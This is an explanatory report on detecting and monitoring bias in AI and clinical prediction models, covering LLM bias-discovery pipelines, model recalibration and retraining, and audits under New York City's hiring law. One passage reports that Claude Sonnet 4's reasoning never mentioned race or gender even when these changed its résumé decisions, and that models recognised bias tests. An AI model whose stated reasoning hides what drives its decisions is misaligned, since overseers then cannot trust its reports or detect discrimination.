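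To validate a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to appeal to that bias. If the judge's error rate rises at all, the system adds the bias to the library, and the next round starts from the larger library. After at most four rounds, the system had found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models. One was a preference for novel information, whether or not it was better.

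This validation is weak. Even if a rewrite had no effect on average, the error rate would rise by chance about half the time, so many useless candidates could enter the library. The rewritten answers were also longer. On one data set, a Llama model's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4% after rewriting, but only to 27.9% when the researchers cut the answers back to about their original length. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause. Cutting an answer short can damage it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but length may well explain much of the increase.

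There is better evidence that the biases also affect larger models. Lai and colleagues used ten biases from a very small model to build a harder test, keeping only examples that a larger model also got wrong. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time on this test.

Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, study stories instead of decisions. They fix the identities in advance (two genders, four racial groups and four religions) and ask models for short stories about such people in 87 places. Another model then lists how each story describes its characters. Because these descriptions aren't fixed in advance, the method can find associations that nobody specified, such as between Asian characters and difficulty communicating, or between Black characters and entrepreneurship.

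A description counts as an association if it passes a significance test at the 5% level and has a distinctiveness score above zero. The score for an identity A is

(stories about A with the description − the lowest such count for any other identity) / all stories about A.

Because the formula uses the lowest count, a description can be "distinctive" of every group but one. If it appeared in 30 of 100 stories about each of three racial groups and in 10 of 100 about the fourth, it would pass both checks for all three. The framework found several hundred associations for most identities, and Pan and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of tests. They checked samples of the extracted descriptions by hand and found 93% precision, but that shows only that the descriptions were really in the stories.

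| System | What people supply | What a model proposes | When a candidate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Applications and a yes-or-no decision | Attributes of the application | Decisions on paired versions differ significantly after correction, and the model rarely cites the attribute |
| Lai and colleagues | Seven known biases, and answers known to be right or wrong | Features of an answer that mislead the judge | The judge's error rate rises by any amount |
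| Pan and colleagues | Identities and places | Descriptions of characters | The description is significant at the 5% level and less common for at least one other identity |

### Why a clean result may not last

A paired test can miss bias because its prompt is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen real résumés under names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. In the simple version of the prompt, these instructions kept the gaps between groups close to zero.

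The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points for three commercial models. Across all settings, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

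The gaps also depended on other parts of the prompt in ways that would have been hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning would not have revealed the gap. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either one.

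Karvonen and Marks largely removed the effect in open models by finding the internal signals that correspond to race and gender and setting them to a neutral value. This kept gaps below 2.5 points. But the method needs labelled examples of each attribute, so it can only remove biases that someone already knows about.

Results also change between generations of models. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only the one from 2023 favoured White candidates. Later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. But their prompts were minimal, so the study doesn't show whether gaps would appear with the kind of detail that Karvonen and Marks added.

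The format of the question also affects the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them as tied every time and usually identified the exercise as a bias test. When the applications differed in quality, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic attribute did. Forcing a choice between two candidates can be more misleading. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that in 41,717 paired comparisons, one group's selection rate appeared to be 39% of another's because of the format and the order of the candidates. The pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues avoids this problem because it never shows the audited model both versions together.

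### How open the search is

Unlike most of the monitors described earlier, paired variation needs neither outcomes nor a record of anyone's group, because it only compares the model's decisions with each other. That comparison can't show which of two decisions was right. It also measures the effect of one attribute with everything else held fixed, so varying ethnic names wouldn't reveal if a model refused one ethnic group more often because of where its members live.

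Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline never tests a bias the proposer doesn't think of. The test with planted biases doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers chose the planted attributes from the proposer's list. The 85% detection rate therefore applies only to biases the proposer had already suggested. A better test of openness would be to have people come up with biases independently and count how many the proposer also suggests.

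If the seasonal farm workers sent in 1% of the lender's applications and the pipeline picked its 30 examples at random, the examples would have only a 26% chance of including even one of theirs. Clustering might raise or lower that chance. The proposer could still propose irregular pay without seeing an example, though the procedure doesn't guarantee that it would. The pipeline could then compare applications with the same yearly income, paid monthly in one and between June and October in the other.

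One remedy is to let people add their own suggestions, which the pipeline allows. Adding 50 human proposals to a list of 100 attributes raises the gap needed for significance by only about 3%. But this remedy works only if somebody suspects the right attribute, and in Amsterdam nobody had listed parenthood.

Another option is to have several models propose biases. In BiasScope, where a teacher model proposes them, one teacher found 29 biases in a Llama judge, another found 19 and a third found only 9 in the same judge. Combining their lists would help if the models overlook different things. If three models each missed half of all biases, together they would miss only an eighth if their misses were independent, but still half if they all missed the same ones.

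Designers can also let the search learn as it goes, as BiasScope does. Its library of biases grew more slowly with each round. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that the system was running out of biases to find, but giving it more data produced more biases, so it may only have exhausted what it could propose from the data it had. In *Can We Trust a Black-box LLM?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) send several software agents across a map of Wikipedia topics to find those on which a model gives biased answers. The agents adjust their routes as they learn, but they can report only topics that are on the map.

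A proposer that refines its own ideas may also favor tests that are likely to confirm them. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a sequence of three numbers and asked them to discover the hidden rule behind it by trying other sequences. The models often tried sequences that fitted their current guess instead of ones that could refute it. Telling the models to challenge their guesses raised the success rate from 42% to 56%. A proposer that favors confirming tests might keep testing new versions of a gender bias it has already found.

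The proposer and the audited model may also share blind spots. Both learned from similar text, and the studies by Arcuschin and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks found gender and race biases in the same direction across models from different makers. Prompting the proposer for what would sway a biased human adds to the problem. This is a good way to find human prejudices, which made up 46 of the 52 effects, but it is less likely to reveal a quirk that only a machine would have, such as a reaction to the order of sentences in an application.

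The model checking the pairs can also miss a flaw because it shares the assumptions of the model that wrote them. In the published excerpts from one pair about formal tone, the casual applicant wants a vacation to relax and have "great times", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" vacation with family. The content of the second request, apart from its tone, makes the applicant sound more responsible. OpenAI models did every step, from proposing attributes to checking the pairs, so a model that associates formality with family life might write such a pair and another with the same association might approve it. Using models from different makers might help, as would having people read a sample of the pairs.

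Assumptions about which groups matter also vary by country. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés written for Singapore. The résumés were anonymised, but the languages and hobbies they listed still hinted at ethnicity and gender. Résumés that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those that suggested Malay or Indian women. An auditor who expected the American pattern, in which women and minorities came out ahead, would have been wrong about the direction of the bias.

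When the search finds something new, a person still has to decide whether it is unfair, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave that decision to the user. The job description in their hiring test didn't ask for Spanish, but an employer might reasonably value it. In a small follow-up, Spanish seemed to help candidates more than French or German did, which suggests that models may have been responding partly to ethnicity. None of those differences remained statistically significant after the full correction, so an employer would have to judge the preference without knowing which explanation was right.

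## Updating the model and checking the gap again

A monitor can raise an alarm because of a fault in the data rather than the model. Singh and colleagues transferred a model for predicting readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whatever their ability to pay, and the model's accuracy fell by about 6%. Their test pointed to one input, the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

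*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a tool at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In its first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number rose to 136, because the hospital had started using the tool on a much broader population. Among the kind of patients it was first used on, the number was 22.

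### What an organisation can change

If the model is at fault, the organisation can withdraw it, but the decisions then go back to whoever made them before, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased. The organisation can also change the threshold above which the model flags people, for everyone or for one group.

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to match recent outcomes and leaves the rest of the model alone. The usual form works on log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

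new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

An intercept correction estimates only *a*, which raises or lowers all predictions together. Linear recalibration also estimates *b*, which spreads the predictions out or draws them closer together. Flexible recalibration replaces the straight line with a curve. Retraining relearns every relation between the inputs and the outcome from newer data.

*Learning from drops*, a review of cancer prediction models, recommends recalibration when a model still ranks patients well and more extensive revision when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found in 2021 that refitting never beat recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, likewise found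 that correcting the intercept was more reliable than refitting when there were few recent outcomes and the error was similar for everyone.

A model's performance can also decline if nobody updates it. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* measured the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who was admitted above a random patient who was not. Without updates, the AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it was still 0.838.

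Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that a vendor's licence can forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining software it has bought. Retraining can also make a successful tool worse. If flagged patients get extra care and recover, a new model trained on their records may rate similar patients as low risk.

### Why one correction for everyone can leave a gap

Suppose a hospital has 900 male and 100 female patients, and its model predicts an average 10% risk of a complication for both groups, with the same spread of scores. The actual risk has fallen to 6% for men but is still 10% for women. Overall, 64 of the 1,000 patients have the complication, so an intercept correction lowers the average prediction to 6.4%.

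| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | 6% | 10% |
| Prediction before the correction | 10% | 10% |
| Prediction after the correction | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The correction lowered everyone's predictions by 3.6 points. The men's predictions, which had been four points too high, are now almost right, but the women's, which had been right, are now 3.6 points too low. A monitor of overall calibration would show that the correction had worked, even though the difference between the two groups' errors is still four points.

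Recalibration that keeps people in the same order affects decisions in the same way as moving a common threshold. It can change the gap in error rates, but it can't move a woman above a man whom the model wrongly ranks higher. Retraining can, but ordinary retraining minimises the average error, and in this hospital men contribute nine-tenths of that average.

Singh and colleagues took a Nebraska model that predicts who has public health insurance and retrained it for Louisiana. Retraining raised the overall AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, but the AUROC in one subgroup was only 0.42, worse than chance. A narrower update, which changed the model only for the subgroup and variables that their test had identified, scored 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup. They chose the subgroup because the retrained model did badly there, and the margins of error are wide, so the contrast may be exaggerated. *Evaluating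 the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports a similar result for predictions of prolonged opioid use. Retraining improved the model overall but didn't remove the disparities for high-risk groups, such as patients who had already taken opioids.

### Ten years of operations in veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed fairness drift over a decade using records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained three random forests on data from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, have an unplanned readmission or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models copied the structure of a widely used surgical risk calculator and did not use race or ethnicity as inputs. The researchers then applied the models to operations from 2014 to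 September 2023 and compared groups every quarter. They did this with the original models and again with versions they updated whenever a drift detector raised an alarm.

The detector tracks overall calibration with a curve that translates each predicted risk into how often the outcome has recently occurred, and it adjusts the curve as new cases arrive. If the model predicts 12% and the curve gives 9%, the calibration error is three points. A program called Adwin (for adaptive windowing) stores a window of recent errors and compares the older part with the newer part at many possible dividing points. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, Adwin raises an alarm and drops the older part. The remaining cases supply the data for the update.

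A statistical test then determines whether to keep the model, correct its intercept, or apply linear or flexible recalibration, favoring the mildest change that works. Full retraining wasn't an option. Over the ten years, this procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Gap | Original model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
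| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Grew | Also grew |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Near its starting size |
| Mortality: accuracy, women and men | Grew | Grew less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Grew | No detectable improvement |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Shrank | Stable, but larger than the original model's in later years |

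The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both racial groups, but it fell faster for Black patients. Updating the model raised accuracy for both groups but left the gap between them in place. In the 2013 test data, the model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so the gap probably closed before it opened in the other direction, and an audit at that point would have found equal accuracy for the two groups.

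The last two rows of the table cover the same model and patients, but the gaps moved in opposite directions. The calibration gap narrowed only because calibration worsened for men while holding steady for women. Updating the model mostly repaired the men's predictions, which brought the gap back. Davis and colleagues think this is due to the imbalance in the data, which contain ten operations on men for every one on a woman.

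Accuracy can be misleading here as well. In 2013 the pneumonia model's accuracy was nine percentage points higher for women than for men, but the share of pneumonia cases it caught was 18 points lower for women. Women got pneumonia less often, and a model that flags few members of a low-risk group will usually be right about them.

Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy but lowered its true positive rate below the 2013 level. In 2013, the researchers had set the threshold for flagging patients at a predicted risk of 8.8%, and readmissions later became rarer. Recalibration probably lowered the predicted risks, so the model flagged fewer patients and missed a larger share of those who were readmitted.

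The researchers compare only Black and White patients when they study race, because the other groups were too small to divide by quarter. The data for 2014 to 2023 include 11,396 operations on Native American patients, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that is about three deaths a quarter, so one death more or less would change the rate by a third. The researchers call the study exploratory. They tested many gaps without correcting for the number of tests, though they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%.

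### How much past data to retrain on

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared ways of retraining. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, about 11,300 patient-weeks in four data sets. The model, a logistic regression, predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar. The researchers divided each data set into six batches by date and either never retrained the model, retrained it on the latest batch only, on a random sample of all past data about the size of one batch, or on all past data. The last four columns give the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points:

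| Retraining | AUROC | Sex | Age | Carer's education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

The paper concludes that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently widened gaps. Its figures only partly support this, because that method gave the smallest gap between the sexes. Retraining on older data as well gave better predictions and smaller gaps on the other three attributes.

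Bilionis and colleagues also counted how often a retrained model reversed its prediction for the same case, and found that up to 7% of predictions flipped between successive versions. The gap between groups can stay the same despite these flips if as many people in each group gain a flag as lose one. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income families and 3.6% of those from higher-income families. If the 496 patients split evenly by income, that is about 13 people against 9, a difference chance could easily produce. The models were also less arbitrary when trained on more data. Across resampled versions of the same records, models built from all past data agreed with each other more than models built from the latest batch.

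### When an update adds an input

An update can also harm a group that nobody had a reason to list before. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts, three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. They added laboratory results, which were available by then for 83% of 78,475 visits, and compared this update with retraining on the old inputs. Each model put the highest-scoring 20% of patients on an alert list.

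| Share of admitted patients on the list | All | Without laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the old inputs | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Updated with laboratory results | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| Updated, with separate thresholds | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The updated model caught more sick patients overall but far fewer of those who had not yet been tested. In a typical test set, 889 admitted patients had no laboratory results, and the number of them on the list fell from 167 to 38. The model had learned that untested patients are usually less ill. It also gave less weight to age, probably because laboratory results carried some of the same information, but untested patients had no results to make up for the change.

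A calibration monitor would have shown the change as an improvement. The retrained model had predicted that 33.9% of patients without results would be admitted, and the updated model predicted 26.7%, closer to the actual 22.7%. The harm came from patients competing for places on the list.

The remedy in the last row reserves the same share of the list for untested patients as they had after ordinary retraining. It worked almost as well at a second hospital, where the update had cut the catch rate for untested patients from 22.6% to 4.9%. But the remedy doesn't control which untested patients get the reserved places, and at the first hospital untested Black patients still did worse than after ordinary retraining (11.7% against 14.2%).

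### Comparing the old model with the new one

To test whether an update reduced a gap, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it and the updated model on the same recent cases. These cases must have known outcomes and must not have been used in training or in any decision to update. Comparing this year's gap with last year's isn't enough, because the population may also have changed.

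Even then, chance can distort the comparison. Suppose the old model has no gap in true positive rates and the new one has a gap of five points. In a sample, the old model's rates will still differ slightly between groups by chance, in one direction or the other. If the auditor records only the size of each difference, these chance differences no longer cancel out. With 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the old model appears to have a gap of two points on average. The update then seems to have added three points instead of five. Averaging over more periods doesn't help, because each period has the same error. Signed differences don't have this bias, so an auditor should publish those too.

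Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each covering ten periods with 1,250 cases per period. The auditor had to say whether the gap had shrunk or grown by more than half a percentage point. With a standard way of calculating the margin of error, the auditor reached a correct verdict in 78 audits, a wrong one in 3, and none in 1,919. Another common method, used on the same data, gave 376 correct verdicts and 43 wrong ones, including 13 reductions that hadn't happened. An organisation that could choose its method afterwards could therefore pick the one that gave the verdict it preferred. Ceross and Zhu want auditors to set the margin beforehand and to justify the method for the data at hand.

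They also ask for each group's separate rates, because a gap can shrink when one group is treated worse. In their example from American employment data, regular updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.5 points.

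### Auditing a model while its owner changes it

An outside audit can take months, and the owner may want to replace the model before the audit ends. In an earlier method, the owner promised not to change the model's answers on a set of test cases, but the set had to be so large that the owner could hardly change the model at all.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study what an auditor needs to know to allow real changes. The auditor needs a sample of the original model's decisions, but doesn't need to know what type of model produced them. The owner must disclose the class of permitted updates, such as all random forests of a certain size. In *weak* auditing, the auditor looks for one model in this class with the same parity gap as the original, within a chosen tolerance. In *strong* auditing, the auditor must find all such models, so that the owner can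 pick any of them.

If the class contains a finite number of models, both kinds of audit are possible with enough data. For an infinite class, weak auditing is possible exactly when the statistical parity (SP) dimension is finite. This dimension measures how many different patterns of group treatment the class can produce. For example, a flexible enough class can approve or refuse two men and one woman in eight ways, but the difference between the men's and the woman's approval rates has only five possible values: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 points. An auditor has to distinguish only these five, so auditing parity is never harder, by this measure, than learning the model's individual decisions. The number of cases needed is proportional to the SP dimension and inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance.

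Neither kind of audit is possible if the class has an infinite VC dimension, which means that for some set of cases of every size, it can produce every combination of yes and no. A model from such a class could match the original on every case in the sample and treat everyone else differently. If the owner reserves the right to make any change, an audit therefore can't be guaranteed to stay valid after the change. Models of a fixed size avoid this problem in practice.

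The required samples can still be large. The paper's formula for finite classes gives an upper bound of about 86,000 decisions for a weak audit with a tolerance of five points, a 5% chance of failure and 1,000 permitted models. In tests on COMPAS and on student records, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. They write that the error in the parity gap stayed below their tolerance of half a point, but their results for 1,000 decisions show errors of 2.3 and 0.8 points.

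The guarantee also covers only the size of the parity gap, so an update could replace a model that favours men by ten points with one that favours women by ten. It does not cover error rates or unlisted groups, and it depends on the population staying the same.

### Carrying out an update

Suppose the lender wants to retrain its model after the farm workers arrive. Before anyone sees the new model's results, the lender should write down the highest false positive rate and the lowest true positive rate it will accept for each group. If it limited only the gap between groups, it could pass by treating the better-off group worse. If the update adds an input, the lender should also set limits for the people who lack that input.

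The lender then runs both models on the same recent borrowers. Say a group has 400 people who repaid, and the old model wrongly flags 40 of them and the new one 52, an increase of three percentage points. If the models disagree on only 32 of these people, chance would typically move the difference by 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points if each model were tested on a separate sample. The true increase could still be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly six points. If the limit is two points, this result doesn't settle whether the new model exceeds it, and small groups will rarely have enough cases to do so. The lender therefore has to decide beforehand whether an uncertain result counts for or against the new model.

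The lender can also use the comparison to find groups nobody listed, by searching all its recorded fields for those whose decisions changed unusually often between the two models. This search doesn't require outcomes, so the lender can run it before the new model makes any real decisions. In the emergency department, such a search would have found the untested patients if a field had recorded whether test results were available.

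The lender should keep the old model ready to use, along with its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs. It should also keep scoring new applications with the old model in the background to continue the comparison. But the old model is the one that set off the alarm, so the lender needs another fallback, such as human review for the affected group.

Finally, the monitor has to start again, because its evidence concerns the old model. As with monthly restarts, the lender should decide in advance how to divide its 5% chance of a false alarm among all the tests it expects to run.

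## Judging an audit and meeting the legal duties

An employer that buys a hiring tool, or a hospital that buys a risk score, usually receives the evidence about bias as a finished report. Every calculation in such a report can be correct while the auditor has left out the harm that matters. Five questions help a reader to find the omissions:

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Which outcome, groups and measure did the auditor use, and who chose them? | The vendor chose them, or the outcome is simply the one the model predicts best. |
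| When and where did the data come from? | They came from other employers, other jobs or an older version of the tool, or somebody made them up. |
| How small a gap could the audit have detected in each group? | Nobody calculated this, or the auditor left out the small groups. |
| What did the auditor search beyond the listed groups? | Nothing. |
| Who can act on a finding? | Only the vendor can change the model, or nobody outside the company will see the report. |

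### New York City's yearly audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was one of the first American laws to require bias audits. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

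The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which can lead to an investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still complied.

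The audit measures statistical parity as a ratio of the groups' selection rates, which doesn't show whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well. For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. These shares can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top 10%, because two groups can have equal shares above the median and very different shares in the top 10%.

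For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Nearly all covered only sex and race, the categories the law requires, and not age or disability. The law lets a vendor pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own applicants. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool was used for. The law also allows test data when real data are scarce, and 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit can't reveal anything about the tool.

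Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. And 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the ratio considerably. Suppose a tool recommends 600 of 1,000 White applicants (60%) and 110 of 200 Black applicants (55%), an impact ratio of 0.92. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 110/300, or 37%, and the ratio would be 0.61. If the tool recommended them all instead, the ratio would be 1.17.

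Gerchick and colleagues calculated ranges like this for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. It's unlikely that everyone with a missing record belongs to one group, and the figure fell to 28% when they divided these people among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. An employer can narrow the range without guessing, because it knows how many of the 100 the tool recommended. If the tool recommended 58, the worst case is that all 58 were White and the 42 rejected were Black, which gives a ratio of 0.73.

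Even without these adjustments, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison involving race. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, because the auditor compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, and a small group can have the highest rate by luck.

### Who complied

The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use software to handle job applications. The others did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period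 as the old ones. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

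The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that a vendor's audit meets the law. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, which now has more money and staff. That warning was about the agency's work in general, so it's weak evidence that enforcement will change for hiring tools.

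### A tool that looks fair on average

Pooling data can hide a disparity even when all the data are real. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, examined 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The employers all used pymetrics, a vendor whose online games are meant to measure applicants' traits, such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The models recommended about 58% of applications, and employers usually rejected the rest without a person considering them.

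Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar result.

Under American guidelines, adverse impact is assessed job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because they tested many positions, they also applied a correction that caps at 5% the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions.

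| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio across all positions | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Tested positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

If the models had recommended these groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in each affected position, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. Grouping the positions by broad occupation revealed the problem only in architecture and engineering.

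Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, on how this can happen. A model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, which Bana called roughly the pattern they found. Suppose it recommends 70% of Black and 50% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% and 60% for finance jobs. With equal numbers of applicants everywhere, both groups have an overall rate of 55%, but the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.67. The study's figures suggest a slightly different pattern, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against White applicants. The overall rates already showed a gap of about six points, far too large to be chance with this many applications. Pooling the positions mostly hid how unevenly that gap was spread across them.

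Fewer than half of the positions had enough data on Black applicants to be tested separately. Even with enough data, a test of a single position can miss a large gap. If a model recommended 180 of 300 White applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.72, but the difference would not be statistically significant. An auditor should therefore publish both the pooled figure and the figure for each position.

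The study's data end before New York began enforcing its law, so they don't show that any of these models passed an audit under it. The study does show what such an audit could miss. Bommasani and colleagues point out that auditors following the city's guidance would apparently have to merge a vendor's data from different employers and positions. The results also don't establish illegal discrimination, because the researchers couldn't measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs or whether a less discriminatory model was available. They studied one vendor, and tools that screen résumés may behave differently.

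They also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none, a higher share than if the models had made independent decisions. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Comparing groups would not detect this harm, because the people affected need not share a race, sex or any other recorded attribute. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so someone would have to link applications across employers to find the pattern.

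It can also be unclear who must act on a finding. Bana told Dunham that the employer bears the legal risk, though usually only the vendor can change the model. A federal judge has ruled in a lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, that the vendor can be treated as an employer under anti-discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

### An audit of a hospital warning system

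An evaluation of CHARTwatch covers much more than selection rates. The system warns staff on the general medical wards of a large academic hospital when a patient is likely to die or need intensive care. Researchers compared a period before the hospital introduced the system with a period when it was in use, from late 2020 to mid-2022. They examined the predictions, the care that followed and patients' outcomes, and broke the results down by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood.

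The true positive rate was similar across groups. The false positive rate was higher for the oldest patients, so the system failed equalised odds by age. After its introduction, staff recorded vital signs more often in every group. Among homeless patients, the share with a new code status order, which records what treatment a patient should get if their heart stops, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share didn't change significantly among other patients. The researchers saw the rise as a possible gain for people whose wishes had often gone unrecorded. The figure doesn't measure how well staff discussed those wishes, which is a reason to ask the patients. The death rate among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, with no significant differences between groups.

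The evaluation also has clear limits. The hospital had no reliable data on race or language, so the researchers used neighbourhoods as proxies. Too few patients died or were transferred for them to examine combined groups such as older homeless women. The researchers didn't know how clinicians had responded to each alert, and other changes at the hospital may explain some of the differences between the two periods. The outcome may also be biased, because doctors decide who goes to intensive care. If they transferred one group too rarely, that group would seem to need it less.

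### How rarely anyone checks

Most systems never get an audit like that. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments by outsiders over ten years for systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone use or have used at least 234 documented algorithms. The audit count comes from the Eticas Foundation, which did much of the counted work itself and wants funders to pay for more audits. The total also depends on what qualifies as an audit, but it would still be small if it were several times larger.

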